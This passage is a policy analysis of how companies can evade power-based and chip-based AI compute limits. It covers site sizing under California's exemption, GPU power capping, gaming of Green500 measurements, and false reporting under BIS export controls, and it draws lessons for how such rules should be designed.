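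Developers may also choose a site's size to stay under a power limit. California requires a state license for thermal power plants of 50 megawatts or more, but its Energy Commission can exempt plants of up to 100 megawatts. These rules cover backup generators at data centers. Developers proposed 99 megawatts for both the Laurelwood project in Santa Clara and the Great Oaks South project in San Jose. This suggests they sized the projects to qualify for the exemption, although the local utility's capacity may also have played a role. For these projects, the commission counted the most power the data center could use. The generators' combined ratings were higher because sites install spares, so a rule based on those ratings could have produced a different result.

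An owner can also divide a project into two sites of 49 megawatts each. Legislators can count connected sites under common control as one, as the proposed US moratorium bill does. Officials would then have to check ownership and network connections as well as the power meter.

Power ratings for individual chips are also adjustable, because the maker sets the thermal design power (TDP). NVIDIA's data sheet lists a TDP of up to 700 watts for the main version of the H100 and 350 watts for a version on a standard expansion card, and describes both as configurable. The card has half the TDP but about 76% of the peak eight-bit speed. The versions also differ in memory and in the number of active circuits, so power explains only part of the difference in speed. Still, a limit on watts per chip would not reduce computing in proportion.

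BIS now asks exporters to state a chip's peak power at its maximum TPP. The independent laboratories that check each shipment must confirm the TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and connection speed, but the rule doesn't list power among these figures.

### More chips at lower power

An operator can respond to a power limit by running its existing chips more slowly. *Great Power, Great Responsibility* (McDonald, Li and colleagues, 2022) measured how this affects training time by training language models on NVIDIA V100s, a chip from 2017, with progressively lower power caps. The last column of the table converts the training times into the total speed an operator could get from the same wattage by adding more chips.

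| Cap per chip (W) | Increase in training time | Speed of one chip | Total speed for the same chip power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | – | 100% | 1.00 |
| 200 | Almost none | About 100% | 1.25 |
| 150 | 6.8% | 94% | 1.56 |
| 100 | 31.4% | 76% | 1.90 |

Cutting the chip's power cap by 40% reduced its speed by only 6%. Power falls faster than speed because a slower chip can also run at a lower voltage, and switching power depends on both. An operator limited to one megawatt of chip power could therefore replace 4,000 chips running at 250 watts with 10,000 running at 100 watts and nearly double its computing.

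The gain is much smaller if the limit covers the whole server. Suppose each chip needs another 185 watts for memory, networking and other equipment, whatever its own cap. This is the proportion Epoch AI calculates for Blackwell servers. Total speed then rises by about 22% with a 150-watt cap and only 16% with a 100-watt cap, because each additional chip also adds 185 watts of overhead. A regulator who wanted a power limit to restrain computing should therefore measure power at the server or the site, not at the chip.

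Makin and Maliakkal cite another experiment, at a supercomputing center, in which capping GPUs at 90% of peak power reduced energy use by 12–15% and lengthened training by 3%. Those figures are probably rough, because they imply that average power fell by 15–17%, more than the cap alone would explain. Like the other results, though, they indicate that a cap saves the operator electricity with little loss of speed.

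Buying more chips is expensive, and some companies and countries can't get them. Where chips are plentiful but grid connections are scarce, as in much of the United States, a power limit would strengthen companies' existing incentive to use power efficiently.

### How the Green500 tightened its rules

The Green500 ranks supercomputers by energy efficiency, calculated as computing speed divided by average power, so a laboratory that wants a higher rank benefits from a lower power reading. For the simplest type of submission, the rules once allowed a laboratory to measure power on as little as one sixty-fourth of the machine, during a fifth of the test run, and extrapolate from that.

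*Node Variability in Large-Scale Power Measurements* (Scogland, Azose and colleagues, 2015) examined systems at eight supercomputing centers and found that the choice of measurement period could change the result by up to 20%. Power falls toward the end of the test on some machines, so a laboratory could get a better score by measuring then. Measuring too small a part of the machine could add another 10–15%, because nominally identical servers draw different amounts of power.

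Together these choices could distort a score by roughly a third, even if the meters were accurate and every laboratory followed the rules. That is about as much as the most efficient supercomputers improve in a year. The Green500 has since required measurements over the whole timed run and on a larger part of the machine.

Supercomputer operators compete in the Green500 mainly for prestige. A company trying to avoid a license or a shutdown would have more reason to look for a favorable measurement period. An AI rule that sets limits in watts would therefore need to specify from the start which equipment to measure, where and for how long.

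### Real reduction, redefinition and false reporting

A company can stay under a limit by reducing the activity that concerns the regulator, by changing what the reported figure covers, or by reporting a false figure. The H20 was partly a real reduction, because each chip sold to Chinese buyers could do much less arithmetic. The A800 was closer to changing what the figure covers, because NVIDIA reduced a real specification but the chip could still do nearly the same AI work.

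False reporting became more important as BIS closed the legal routes. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that the 2023 rule covered the relevant chips well enough for widespread smuggling to replace legal circumvention. Some legal redesign continued, as with the H20, but the argument is broadly sound because a clear definition makes it harder to comply in name only, and a buyer determined to get the restricted chip then has to report falsely.

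Chip factories have trouble detecting such lies. CSET explains that factories can't calculate TPP or density from a customer's design files, so they depend mainly on what the customer tells them. In *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, the Washington think tank CSIS describes a case in which chips made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC reached Huawei despite the controls. CSIS says the case showed how Chinese firms can use shell companies and intermediary design firms.

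BIS has responded with figures that a factory can check more easily. Since 2023, a factory has had to investigate further if a design will have more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) added what the agency calls "objective, bright-line rules" for factories. The laboratory tests introduced in 2026 go further because someone other than the seller measures the chip, but they confirm only what leaves the United States. In *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, the AI policy think tank IAPS describes enforcement of the new policy as weak.

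Thresholds on training operations are easier to evade through false reporting than limits on chips, because an inspector can test a chip after its sale but can't count the operations in a training run after it ends. Developers can also exploit the definition of which operations count, especially through distillation and publicly released synthetic data. The advantage of these thresholds is that a more efficient chip or a lower power cap doesn't reduce the count, so a developer who reports honestly under fixed definitions can lower it only by training less or finding a better algorithm.

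Power use is harder to misreport than operation counts, as long as a utility or inspector controls every meter, including those on the site's own generators. Operators are then more likely to cut their power use than to falsify it, with little or no loss of computing, because they can buy newer chips, lower the chips' power caps or use narrower number formats. A company could do all three openly without breaking the limit.
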